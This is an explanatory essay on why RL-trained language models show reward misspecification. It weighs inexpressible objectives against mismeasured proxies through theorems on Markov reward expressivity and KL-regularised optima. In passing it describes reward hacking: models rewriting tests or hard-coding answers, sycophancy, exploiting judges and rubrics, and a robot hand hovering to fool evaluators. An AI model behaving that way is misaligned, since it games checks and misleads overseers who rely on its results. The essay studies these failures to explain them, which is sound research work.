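# Inexpressible objectives or mismeasured ones: explaining observed reward misspecification in language models

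## The two explanations and the questions that separate them

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward that training maximises and what the system's designers want. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program makes attempts, receives a number for each, and shifts towards whatever earned higher numbers. Developers apply these methods late in a language model's training, after it has learned to continue text, to turn it into a useful assistant or a better programmer. The resulting models sometimes fail in ways that still earn a high reward, and there are two competing explanations for this. The first is that no numerical reward of this kind could have encoded what the designers wanted. The second is that a suitable reward existed, but the designers trained on a poor measurement of it.

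### One pass through training

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model writes eight responses, which differ because it draws each word at random from a probability distribution. A scoring program runs each function on five test lists and returns 1 if all five outputs are right and 0 otherwise. An update then changes the model's parameters slightly to make responses with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable, and training moves on to the next prompt. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability, and they call the rule that assigns the score the reward function. Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* describes the usual set-up for language, in which the whole response counts as one action and receives one reward at the end.

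The update depends only on that number. A function that sorts the list and picks the middle element earns 1, and so does a function that checks for the five test lists and prints a stored answer for each.

The number can come from several places. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Nathan Lambert's textbook, the *RLHF Book*, credits with the success of ChatGPT, it comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give that response the higher score. Training lowers −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the score the network gives a response and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This quantity is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the other, and large when it scores lower. After training,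 the network can score responses that nobody has compared.

For mathematics and code, developers often use a verifier instead, which is a program, such as a test suite or an answer checker, whose output serves as the reward. Where no program can check the answer, they can use a judge, which is a language model instructed to score responses, often against a written list of criteria (a rubric). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calculate the reward from a rubric, though it calls the judge a "verifier". Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the sum of their weights divided by the sum of all the positive weights. For example, a medical rubric might give +5 for advising emergency care, +3 for asking about current medicines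 and −4 for stating a wrong dose. A response that advises emergency care but states a wrong dose earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

Many recipes also include a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, named after a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, and subtract an amount from the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the copy's. They do this because the reward is only a proxy for quality, and if the policy is optimised too hard against it, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. However, Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of his course on the subject that many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents drop the penalty, including those for the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. When his own team trained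 agents to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team left it out of the final recipe.

Four failures of models trained in these ways are well documented. Coding models write programs that pass the supplied tests without solving the problem, or they rewrite the tests. Chat models agree with users and flatter them when an honest answer would do neither, which is called sycophancy. Models pad their answers with text that adds little substance. Policies trained against an automated judge learn to produce whatever it scores highly. For example, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes responses that satisfy the literal wording of a rubric while violating its intended meaning.

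### Hard to write down, or impossible to encode

The first explanation is an expressivity gap, meaning that no reward function of the form in use encodes the intended objective. Reinforcement learning ordinarily assumes that there is no such gap, an assumption known as the reward hypothesis. In Rich Sutton and Michael Littman's standard wording, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected running total of one number that the learner receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions an objective must meet for the hypothesis to hold, and some objectives do not meet them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should relax.

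The second explanation, proxy measurement error, is that a suitable reward exists but the proxy (the reward actually used in training) differs from it because of wrong criteria, wrong labels, poor generalisation or incomplete coverage. This is compatible with the reward hypothesis, which claims only that a suitable reward exists. Someone who fully accepts that hypothesis can still expect all four failures, because a reward can exist without anyone having it.

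People confuse the two explanations partly because "hard to express" can mean either that people struggle to write an objective down or that a reward of a given form cannot represent it. The *RLHF Book* motivates its subject by the "often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the behaviour people want from a language model is difficult to write as a simple scalar function. Both remarks concern the first meaning. Both works then describe learning a reward from comparisons, which assumes that a suitable scalar reward exists and that people who could never define it can still tell which of two responses should score higher. An expressivity gap would affect a learned reward as much as a hand-written one of the same form.

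Much recent theory uses notation that assumes a true reward function exists, which rules out inexpressible objectives before any evidence is considered. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy, and treat verbosity, sycophancy and tampering with evaluators as ways of exploiting the difference r* − r̃. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly starts from a "gold reward" that perfectly quantifies a user's preferences.

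In Wang and colleagues' model, the true objective is a single score that depends on features such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The damage occurs because the proxy gives equal scores to responses of unequal worth, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. This is measurement error, although they also write of compressing rich human values into a single score, which sounds like an expressivity gap. Their model is not evidence against the expressivity explanation, because they assume that the true objective is a single score.

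*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates the two explanations for language models. Under "problem misspecification", it claims that an individual's values are difficult to represent with a reward function and that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. Under "reward misgeneralization and hacking", it claims that a reward model can be a poor proxy even when every label it learned from was correct, and that optimising an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking, in which the policy gets a high reward for bad behaviour. The paper calls all four problems fundamental.

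Casper and colleagues use "fundamental" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. They mean that overcoming the problem would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, which leaves the cause open. In their appendix they weaken the claim further, describing both the individual-values problem and misgeneralisation as "marginal" members of the category that could be improved in practice. They attribute the diverse-society problem to AI alignment in general rather than to RLHF.

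The survey's first heading, individual values, also groups different kinds of problems: context that the training examples leave out, preferences that change over time, mistaken models of how people make decisions, and doubts about the reward hypothesis itself. Only the last is clearly an expressivity gap. Fuller examples would supply the missing context, and a better model of human choice would correct the mistaken one. In both cases the reward would still be a single number.

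The survey also reflects its time. Casper and colleagues were writing about reward models that developers fit to human comparisons. The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates only from autumn 2024, according to the *RLHF Book*, and rubrics with automated judges have spread since. A problem that is fundamental to RLHF in their sense may not arise when the reward comes from a test suite, which has other problems.

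### Five questions and four verdicts

Attributing a particular failure to a cause takes five questions, in this order:

1. What do the designers want, stated without reference to a reward?
2. Does a reward of the form in use encode it?
3. Could anyone compute or observe that reward during training?
4. Where did the proxy depart from it?
5. Did the proxy in fact favour the failure, or did the optimiser or the model's generalisation produce it?

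Casper and colleagues describe an experiment that offers a simple test case for the two explanations. Researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object in a three-dimensional environment, with human evaluators who watched two-dimensional renderings of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the evaluators' viewpoint and the object, which made it look as if it were grasping the object.

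The first question prevents circular reasoning. If designers define their objective as whatever r* scores highest, then a reward encodes it by definition, which already settles the second question. They have to state the objective as a list of acceptable behaviours or as an ordering of behaviours from worse to better. In the hand example, the objective is that the fingers hold the object.

If no reward of the form in use encodes that objective, there is an expressivity gap. The fourth question then has no answer for that part of the objective, because there is no correct reward for the proxy to depart from. Whether there is a gap depends on what the "form" includes. A reward computed from the three-dimensional positions of a hand and an object can easily encode a grasp, but one computed from a single camera image can't, because the same image can show either a grasp or a hand hovering in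 front of the object. If a second camera closes the gap, the gap is far from showing that the reward hypothesis fails. Anyone who reports an expressivity gap therefore has to say which inputs and computations they have ruled out.

An objective is unmeasurable if it passes the second question but fails the third, meaning that a reward encodes it but nobody can compute or observe that reward during training. Bowling and colleagues point out that some preferences yield a reward that depends on everything that has happened so far, which an observer with limited memory may be unable to compute. An objective that is merely difficult to measure does not qualify. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which human evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. A reward that subtracts a point for each critical error exists, and although those evaluators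 could not supply it, better-equipped ones might. Measurement would have been easier for the robotic hand, because the environment's coordinates would have shown whether it was holding anything.

Once there is a computable reward, the fourth question is where the proxy went wrong. For the robotic hand, the error was in the labels. The evaluators could not tell hovering from grasping, so their approval reflected how the scene looked from one angle. This is proxy measurement error, and Casper and colleagues class the problem as tractable because one can show evaluators everything the policy observes.

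An error in a proxy may be unrelated to the failure under investigation. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that disagreements between a proxy and the true reward can harm training, leave it unaffected or help it. Plesner and colleagues found something similar in practice. They trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions with different judges, then had three stronger models grade the results. GPT oss 20B agreed with the stronger models' verdicts more closely than Grok 4.20 did, yet the policy trained with GPT oss 20B scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46. The stronger models are imperfect references, however, and the researchers measured agreement on a fixed set of responses, not on those the policy came to write. Some very weak judges also did spoil training. Despite these limits, the finding shows that counting a proxy's errors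 cannot answer the fifth question.

Answering the fifth question requires comparing the proxy's scores for the failing response and the response the designers wanted. If the proxy scored the failing response higher, the reward taught the failure. If it scored the failing response lower, the cause lies outside the reward, and there are several candidates. The optimiser may never have tried the better behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) traces one set of failures to models that were competent enough at the start to lock into a rewarding strategy before they found the safe one. The same paper reports that frontier models game specifications without any training on the task, so no reward from that task can have taught them to. A policy may also learn from faultless rewards and still generalise to the wrong goal in deployment, or it may keep a habit from its pretraining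 text. Sycophancy, for example, appears in models before any RLHF, and Casper and colleagues judged in 2023 that it was unclear how much RLHF causes it.

A proxy reward can also score the intended and unintended behaviours equally. The evaluators of the robotic hand could not distinguish hovering from grasping, so their flawed labels led the proxy to reward both equally, and the optimiser selected hovering, presumably because it was easier to learn. Measurement error is still the better explanation here, since a correct reward would have favoured grasping.

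One failure can have several of these causes at once. Lambert and Calandra note that the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation are numerically decoupled, so a fault at any link between them can produce the same bad behaviour at the end. Casper and colleagues give an example that spans two links. If a confident tone and correct answers go together in the base model's text, a reward model will learn to score confidence as if it were quality and will then reinforce it in the policy. Expressivity gaps can also combine with measurement error. A population may disagree so deeply that no single reward suits everyone, while the developers also draw their labels from an unrepresentative part of it. Better sampling would fix the second problem but not the first, so anyone attributing the failure has to state how much of it is due to each.

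## Testing whether any reward encodes the objective

Whether a reward encodes an objective is a mathematical question that a computer can answer in a small enough environment. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe the problem using two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice wants something done, and Bob is a learning agent who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice first decides what she wants, without reference to a reward, and then looks for a reward that conveys it.

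Bob's environment has finitely many states and actions. At each step he takes an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. Abel and colleagues allow Alice only a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy's value is the total discounted reward Bob can expect if he follows it from the start state.

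### Three ways to state a task

Abel and colleagues let Alice state her task in any of three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies. A reward encodes the set if all the acceptable policies share the highest value and every other policy has a lower one. A looser criterion lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each of them beats every unacceptable one.
- An ordering of policies. A reward encodes it if the policies' values fall in the same order. Alice may leave some pairs unranked.
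- An ordering of trajectories, which are records of the states Bob passed through and the actions he took over a fixed number of steps. Here the discounted total along each trajectory has to match Alice's ranking. She might rank reaching the goal safely within thirty steps level with reaching a halfway point within twenty, and both above everything else.

Naming a single best policy would be simpler, but it leaves out how the other policies compare. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. If Alice specifies only "reach the goal as fast as possible", she hasn't said whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, though she surely has a view on that.

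### A task that no reward encodes

Abel and colleagues consider three ways of stating a task and prove that, for each one, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. All three proofs use the same example, which has two states, left and right, and two actions, A and B. Bob starts on the left and switches sides after every step, whichever action he takes. He has four deterministic policies, AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter is his action on the left and the second is his action on the right. Alice wants him to choose each action in exactly one state, so she accepts AB and BA and rejects AA and BB.

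A Markov reward for this environment consists of four numbers. Write L_A and L_B for the rewards for each action on the left, and R_A and R_B for those on the right. Under AB, Bob earns L_A, then γR_B, then γ²L_A, and so on, which adds up to (L_A + γR_B)/(1 − γ²). The other policies' values have the same denominator, and their numerators are:

- AA: L_A + γR_A
- BA: L_B + γR_A
- BB: L_B + γR_B

The values of AA and BB have the same sum as the values of AB and BA, because each sum contains all four rewards once. Suppose AB and BA are both optimal, with value v. Then the values of AA and BB add up to 2v, and since neither can exceed v, both must equal v. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. No reward meets the looser criterion either, because two policies can't both have higher values than two others if the pairs have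 the same sum.

Alice has to set the rewards on the left without knowing what Bob does on the right. If she rewards A more on the left, she has to reward A more on the right too, or BA will score lower than AB. But then AA scores higher than both.

Abel and colleagues add that even with a different discount or different rules for moving between states, no reward would encode this task. They find the same problem with a more natural task, "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is Bob's position. No reward makes the four one-direction policies better than all the others.

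A reward can express Alice's task if the state also records Bob's previous action. She can then give him a reward of 1 whenever he switches actions, and he can earn every reward only by behaving like AB or BA. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and several co-authors later resolved the example with a similar change. The gap therefore depends on what the state records, just as the gap for the robotic hand depended on what the cameras showed.

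Abel and colleagues give a second, less troubling kind of counterexample, in which Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state Bob never reaches. No reward separates the two policies, but they produce identical behaviour.

### Finding a reward, or proving that there is none

Working such examples by hand is slow, so Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that does it for any finite environment. For each policy it needs to consider, the algorithm first calculates how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If ρ is the list of these frequencies and R is the list of unknown rewards, the policy's value is ρ·R, the sum of each frequency times its matching reward. This value is linear in the rewards, so "this policy beats that one" becomes a linear inequality, and linear programming can search for rewards that satisfy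 many such inequalities at once.

The program requires all policies in the acceptable set to have equal value and each competing policy to have a value at least ε lower. It maximizes ε under these constraints. If the maximum is positive, the program returns the rewards that achieve it. Otherwise, no Markov reward encodes the set.

Comparing the acceptable policies with every other policy would be impractical in all but tiny environments, since ten states and three actions already allow 59,049 deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues compare them only with what they call the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because Bob can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time without losing value. If he starts with an unacceptable policy and reaches an acceptable optimum, he must pass through the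 fringe, so the starting policy can't be better than the fringe policy he passes through.

In the two-state example, the fringe is AA and BB. The program requires each to be worth at most v − ε, so their values can sum to at most 2v − 2ε. But their values sum to 2v, so ε can't be positive, which means no reward encodes the objective.

The method runs in polynomial time, but only if rewards can take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem for policy orderings is NP-hard when Alice may use only a limited set of values, such as 0 and 1. Nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

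To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment and ran the program on each set. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the sets and how much the policies in a set differed. By default, the environment had four states and three actions, and each set held two policies. In nearly every setting, no reward encoded some of the sets. The share that a reward could encode fell as the sets grew and as their policies became less alike, and it was higher under the looser criterion. They conclude that inexpressible tasks are not confined to contrived cases, though they warn that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

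Random sets of policies are a poor guide to how often no reward can encode a task that people want. The argument about the fringe also implies that a reward can encode a set of two policies only if they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, and only 8 of the other 80 differ from a given one in just one state. A reward can therefore encode at most one in ten pairs drawn uniformly at random, in any environment of that size. When people accept several policies, it is usually because the policies have something in common, and nobody has measured how often a reward fails to encode those sets.

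In another experiment from the same work, a reward did encode the objective. In the grid with the goal and the fire, Bob now slips sideways on 35% of his moves. The acceptable set contained two extremely cautious policies, which never step towards the fire from a neighbouring cell and rely on slips to make progress. The program found a reward for this set, and a standard learning algorithm quickly learned an acceptable policy from it. The researchers also trained policies with the usual reward for this grid, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Averaged over 50 runs, these policies never quite matched the acceptable set, because the usual reward makes different policies optimal. If Alice had wanted caution and used the usual reward, the result would have been a proxy measurement error.

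### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

Designers are more likely to ask for several things at once, for caution, or for an agent that avoids getting stuck than to state an objective as a list of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, prove that a Markov reward can rarely express such demands. They treat a task as an ordering of all policies, including those that choose actions at random.

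Suppose a designer has several reward functions, say one for usefulness and one for safety, and a rule for ranking policies by their totals on each. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can produce the same ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. The theorem resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that, under certain conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

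An environment with one state shows why other rules fail. Action X earns one unit of usefulness and action Y earns one unit of safety. Writing average usefulness and safety per step as a pair, always choosing X gives (1, 0), always choosing Y gives (0, 1), and tossing a coin each time gives (½, ½). If the designer ranks policies by their worst score, the coin toss is best, because its worst score is ½ and the others' is 0. But a weighted sum gives the coin toss the average of what it gives the other two, so the coin toss can never score higher than both. The same problem arises if the designer wants as much usefulness as possible subject to a safety average of at least ½.

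A lexicographic objective, which puts safety first and uses usefulness only to break ties, fails for a different reason. Whatever finite weight w the designer puts on safety, a policy that is one unit more useful can outscore a safer one if the safety gap is smaller than 1/w. Skalse and Abate show that all these rules fail except in degenerate cases, such as when one reward is always the lowest and so alone decides every worst-case comparison.

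Risk raises a similar difficulty. Many people would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent this by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to each payoff. The certain 5 then scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Doing the same with rewards would require a second Markov reward whose total along every trajectory is the square root of the first one's total. Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward exists if the discount is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one's totals must equal the other's multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, and such a change does not affect attitudes to risk.

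The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including sequences that the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate concede that a Markov reward can reproduce any transformation of the total if the environment is shaped like a tree, so that no state ever recurs, as when a text grows word by word. They set this case aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would stop working in a different one.

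Skalse and Abate also discuss modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising every state that has no way back. However, no single reward expresses it in all environments, because the states with no way back vary. Skalse and Abate consider the single-environment reward unsatisfactory, since someone would have to list those states by hand. That is a fair complaint about how hard the reward is to write, but the reward still exists for an agent that trains and works in one known environment.

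Abel and colleagues give a related example in which an action has opposite effects in two environments. Each environment has a reward that encodes the task, but no single reward encodes it in both. They assume that the reward depends only on the state. If it could also depend on the action, one reward would encode that task in both environments.

### Which preferences have a Markov reward

All these results give examples or classes of tasks that fail. Bowling and colleagues instead work out which preferences have a Markov reward. They start from a person's preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that yield one history or another with given probabilities. Four of their five conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

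- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if one outcome is best, another worst and a third in between, some lottery over the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.

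Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. We can turn u into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. This reward can depend on the whole history, so it is not generally Markov.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the dependence on history. It requires that adding the same step t to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth, u, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward r and discount γ represent them, with u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for any later history h.

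Alice's two-state task violates this last axiom. She wants Bob to choose B on the right if he has just chosen A on the left, and A if he has just chosen B. Multiplying a difference by a nonnegative factor can't reverse its sign, so no such factor fits her preferences.

Objectives with a limit violate independence instead. Suppose a designer wants the highest payoff with an average cost of at most 1. A cautious plan has payoff 1 and cost 1, and a bold plan has payoff 3 and cost 2, so the designer prefers the cautious plan. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen plan is carried out or nothing is done, at no cost. Both plans then stay within the limit on average, so the designer prefers the bold plan for its higher payoff.

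The axioms also help to show which gaps a better description of the state would close. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between earning 0 and earning 1. If its designer cares enough about reducing variance, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can't encode this preference if the state omits the first payment, because the preference then violates temporal γ-indifference. Adding the first payment to the state solves the problem. Adding more history to the state would not help the designer with the cost limit, whose preferences violate an axiom that any ranking by expected total reward satisfies.

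Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms the condition that a person can compare two futures without knowing the past that led to them. They prove that such preferences can be represented by a reward for each step and a positive multiplier on everything that follows it. As a rule of thumb, a designer can therefore look for an expressivity gap of the two-state kind by asking whether anything missing from the state would change which continuation is better.

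A task without a Markov reward may still have some other exact mathematical statement. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives, which makes 289 ordered pairs. For each pair they proved whether the first formalism can express every policy ordering that the second can, in every environment. Five of the formalisms can each express an ordering that the other four can't:

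- Linear temporal logic, which scores a trajectory 1 if a formula such as "never touch the fire" is true of it and 0 otherwise. With only two scores, it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in an environment without chance.
- Limit average reward, the average per step over an unlimited future, which ignores anything that differs only early on.
- Reward machines, which add a finite memory to a Markov reward.
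- Regularised reinforcement learning, which subtracts a penalty calculated from the policy's own action probabilities, as the KL penalty does.
- A function applied to the expected total. This can encode "make the outcome at least 50% likely, and more than that doesn't matter", which no method of scoring individual trajectories can do.

The formalisms at the top of the comparison can express everything below them, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general. Some are so expressive because their definitions are permissive. For example, one equivalence that Subramani and colleagues prove needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. They also consider only policies that base each action on the current state.

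### One best policy or a whole ordering

How much these theorems can explain depends on how much of the objective a reward has to encode. Skalse and Abate point out that if a task is a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a Markov reward can always encode it. The designer gives a reward of 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action. This also works if several actions are acceptable in each state, provided that the designer accepts every combination of them. No Markov reward can encode Alice's two-state task, because she accepts both actions in both states but rejects two of the combinations. A Markov reward also cannot make a policy that must randomise uniquely optimal, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

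Skalse and Abate call the single-policy version of the problem "rather trivial" and require the reward to order all policies correctly. They require this because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. Subramani and colleagues give the same reason.

The grid with the fire supports their point. Suppose Alice writes the 0 and −1 reward to make Bob take the quickest route to the goal. If Bob stands still forever, he loses 1 at every step, for a total of −20 with a discount factor of 0.95. If he takes a couple of wrong steps and walks into the fire, the episode ends and he loses no more than 2. The reward has the right optimum, but it ranks burning far above standing still. If training stops early, Bob may well walk into the fire, the outcome Alice most wanted to avoid.

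But this supports a weaker requirement than the one Skalse and Abate adopt. If training stops short of the optimum, the reward only needs to rank correctly the policies that training can reach. In their theorems, a reward fails if it misranks a single pair of policies, however slight the mistake. Suppose the designer who puts safety first settles for a weighted sum that gives safety 1,000 times as much weight as usefulness. The sum misranks two policies only when the safer one's advantage in safety is less than a thousandth of its disadvantage in usefulness, a mistake few designers would notice. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer can lose by approximating an inexpressible objective with a Markov reward, and the practical importance of their results depends largely on the answer.

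A correct ordering also doesn't guarantee good training. Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside the reward's role in guiding learning. A reward given only at the end of a long maze may order every policy correctly, but an agent that never finds the exit learns nothing from it. Requiring a full ordering is a reasonable precaution against imperfect training, but a full ordering is neither necessary nor sufficient for training to succeed.

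Explaining a failure that has already happened requires even less than an ordering, because there are only two policies to compare, the one the designers wanted and the one training produced. Let ρ_w and ρ_f be the frequencies with which the wanted and the failing policy take each action in each state, and set the reward for each action in each state to the difference, ρ_w − ρ_f. The wanted policy's value then exceeds the failing policy's by the sum of the squares of these differences. This sum is positive whenever the frequencies differ, so in every such case some Markov reward gives the wanted policy a higher value.

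The exception is a policy with memory. Suppose Bob tosses a coin once at the start and then follows either AB or BA throughout. On average, he takes each action in each state exactly as often as if he had tossed a coin between AA and BB, so no Markov reward can distinguish the two behaviors unless the state records more information.

Otherwise, an expressivity gap arises only when several demands conflict. In the two-state example, ranking AB above AA requires a higher reward for B than for A on the right, while ranking BA above BB requires the opposite. A reward can satisfy either demand, but not both. If Alice would be content with AB alone, she can drop one of the demands, and the gap disappears. Anyone who blames a failure on expressivity therefore has to name the conflicting demands, explain why the designers could not give one up, and show that the conflict caused the observed failure.

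## What the limits become for a language model

No Markov reward could encode Alice's two-state task because Bob's state did not record what he had just done. A language model's state includes its past actions, because its input for each new word contains everything it has written so far. This removes most of the limits on what a Markov reward can encode about a single response. Limits remain for requirements that span several responses, such as giving the same verdict to two users with opposite opinions.

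### The text so far is the state

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *CPGD* (2025) describes two common ways to treat text generation as a decision problem. At the token level, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. At the response level, the state is only the prompt, and the entire response is one action that ends the episode. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF mixes the two, because the reward model scores the finished response and training applies that score as a reward at the last token.

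At the last token, the state and action together contain the whole prompt and response. Any score of the finished text is therefore a Markov reward, however much it depends on earlier tokens.

For example, suppose designers accept British or American spelling but not a mixture, and a response contains two words whose spelling differs between the two. If the reward for each word depends on that word alone, no reward encodes this demand, for the same reason that none encoded Alice's. But a program that reads the finished response can give 1 if both words follow the same style and 0 if they don't, so the two accepted styles tie for the highest value.

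The same method works for several other objectives that Markov rewards cannot express in general. Skalse and Abate conceded an exception that covers a growing text, so a risk-averse designer can give a final reward equal to the square root of a response's total points. A temporal-logic formula or a rule that needs memory can also become a score of the finished text. Subramani and colleagues found that arbitrary functions from trajectories to numbers are strictly more expressive than Markov rewards. However, the two are equally expressive for a single response of limited length.

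This argument assumes that the score depends on the whole response. Many mathematics verifiers check only the final answer, so their reward can't express a requirement for valid working, since invalid working can lead to the same answer. A verifier that also checks the working closes this expressivity gap.

Agents, which are models that run commands and use tools over many steps, can break the assumption in two ways. One is through truncated context. Suppose a user first forbids changes to a billing folder, and the software later drops that message to make room for newer text. If the trainer scores the full log, the reward can still penalise a change to the folder, but the policy can no longer act differently depending on whether the user gave that instruction. This is a limit on the policy rather than on the reward. If the judge also reads only the truncated text, the reward can't encode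 the rule either.

A reward computed from the transcript also misses effects that never appear there. The same clean-up command might delete temporary files on one computer and a customer's data on another, and print nothing on either. Both runs would get the same score. Abel and colleagues give an example of a task that needs a different reward in each of two environments, and conclude that the reward's designer must know precisely which environment the learner will inhabit. When the language model is acting as an agent, the trainer can inspect the disk after the run and include the findings in the reward.

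### The optimum under a KL penalty

Even when a score of the text is available, the policies it can make optimal depend on the training objective. If training maximises only the expected reward, some deterministic policy is always among the best, but this need not be true with a KL penalty.

Take one prompt. Let π(y) be the policy's probability of giving response y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, r(y) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Training then maximises

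Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where both sums run over all possible responses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Adding a little probability to response y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, or else moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the policy. So log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals r(y)/β plus a constant, which gives

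π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

A designer can also run this formula backwards. Given a target policy π*, the reward

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)]

makes that target the optimum, and adding the same constant to every response's reward changes nothing. The one condition is that the target and the reference have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same responses. If the reference gives a response no chance at all, no finite reward can introduce it. If the target rules out a response that the reference allows, its reward would have to be minus infinity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the corresponding fact about the optimum, which is unique and keeps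 every response that the reference allows. Language models ordinarily give every token at least a tiny probability, so this condition excludes few targets of interest, except those that require the model never to do something.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a similar result for problems with many steps. They give the policy a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference policy that gives all actions equal probability. Every policy that takes each action with positive probability is then optimal for some reward, which they write in terms of the policy's log probabilities.

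A coin shows how this works. Suppose a user asks the model to toss a coin, the reference model answers heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3, and the designers want an even split. With β = 0.1, the reward for tails must exceed the reward for heads by

0.1 × [log(0.5/0.3) − log(0.5/0.7)] = 0.1 × log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.085.

We can check this by dividing 0.085 by 0.1 and taking the exponential, which gives about 2.33. Multiplying the reference's 0.3 for tails by 2.33 gives 0.7, the same as for heads, so the two answers become equally likely.

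Without the KL penalty, no reward makes the even split the only optimal policy. If one side earns more than the other, the model does best by always answering with that side. If they earn the same, the even split is optimal, but so is every other policy, including one that always answers heads. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pull towards a single outcome to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that training favours outcomes that are rare relative to their reward. With equal rewards, this pushes the model towards an even split without any penalty. The reward then depends on the policy as well as the response, so this changes the form of the reward and not just its content.

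### From a suitable reward to a trained model

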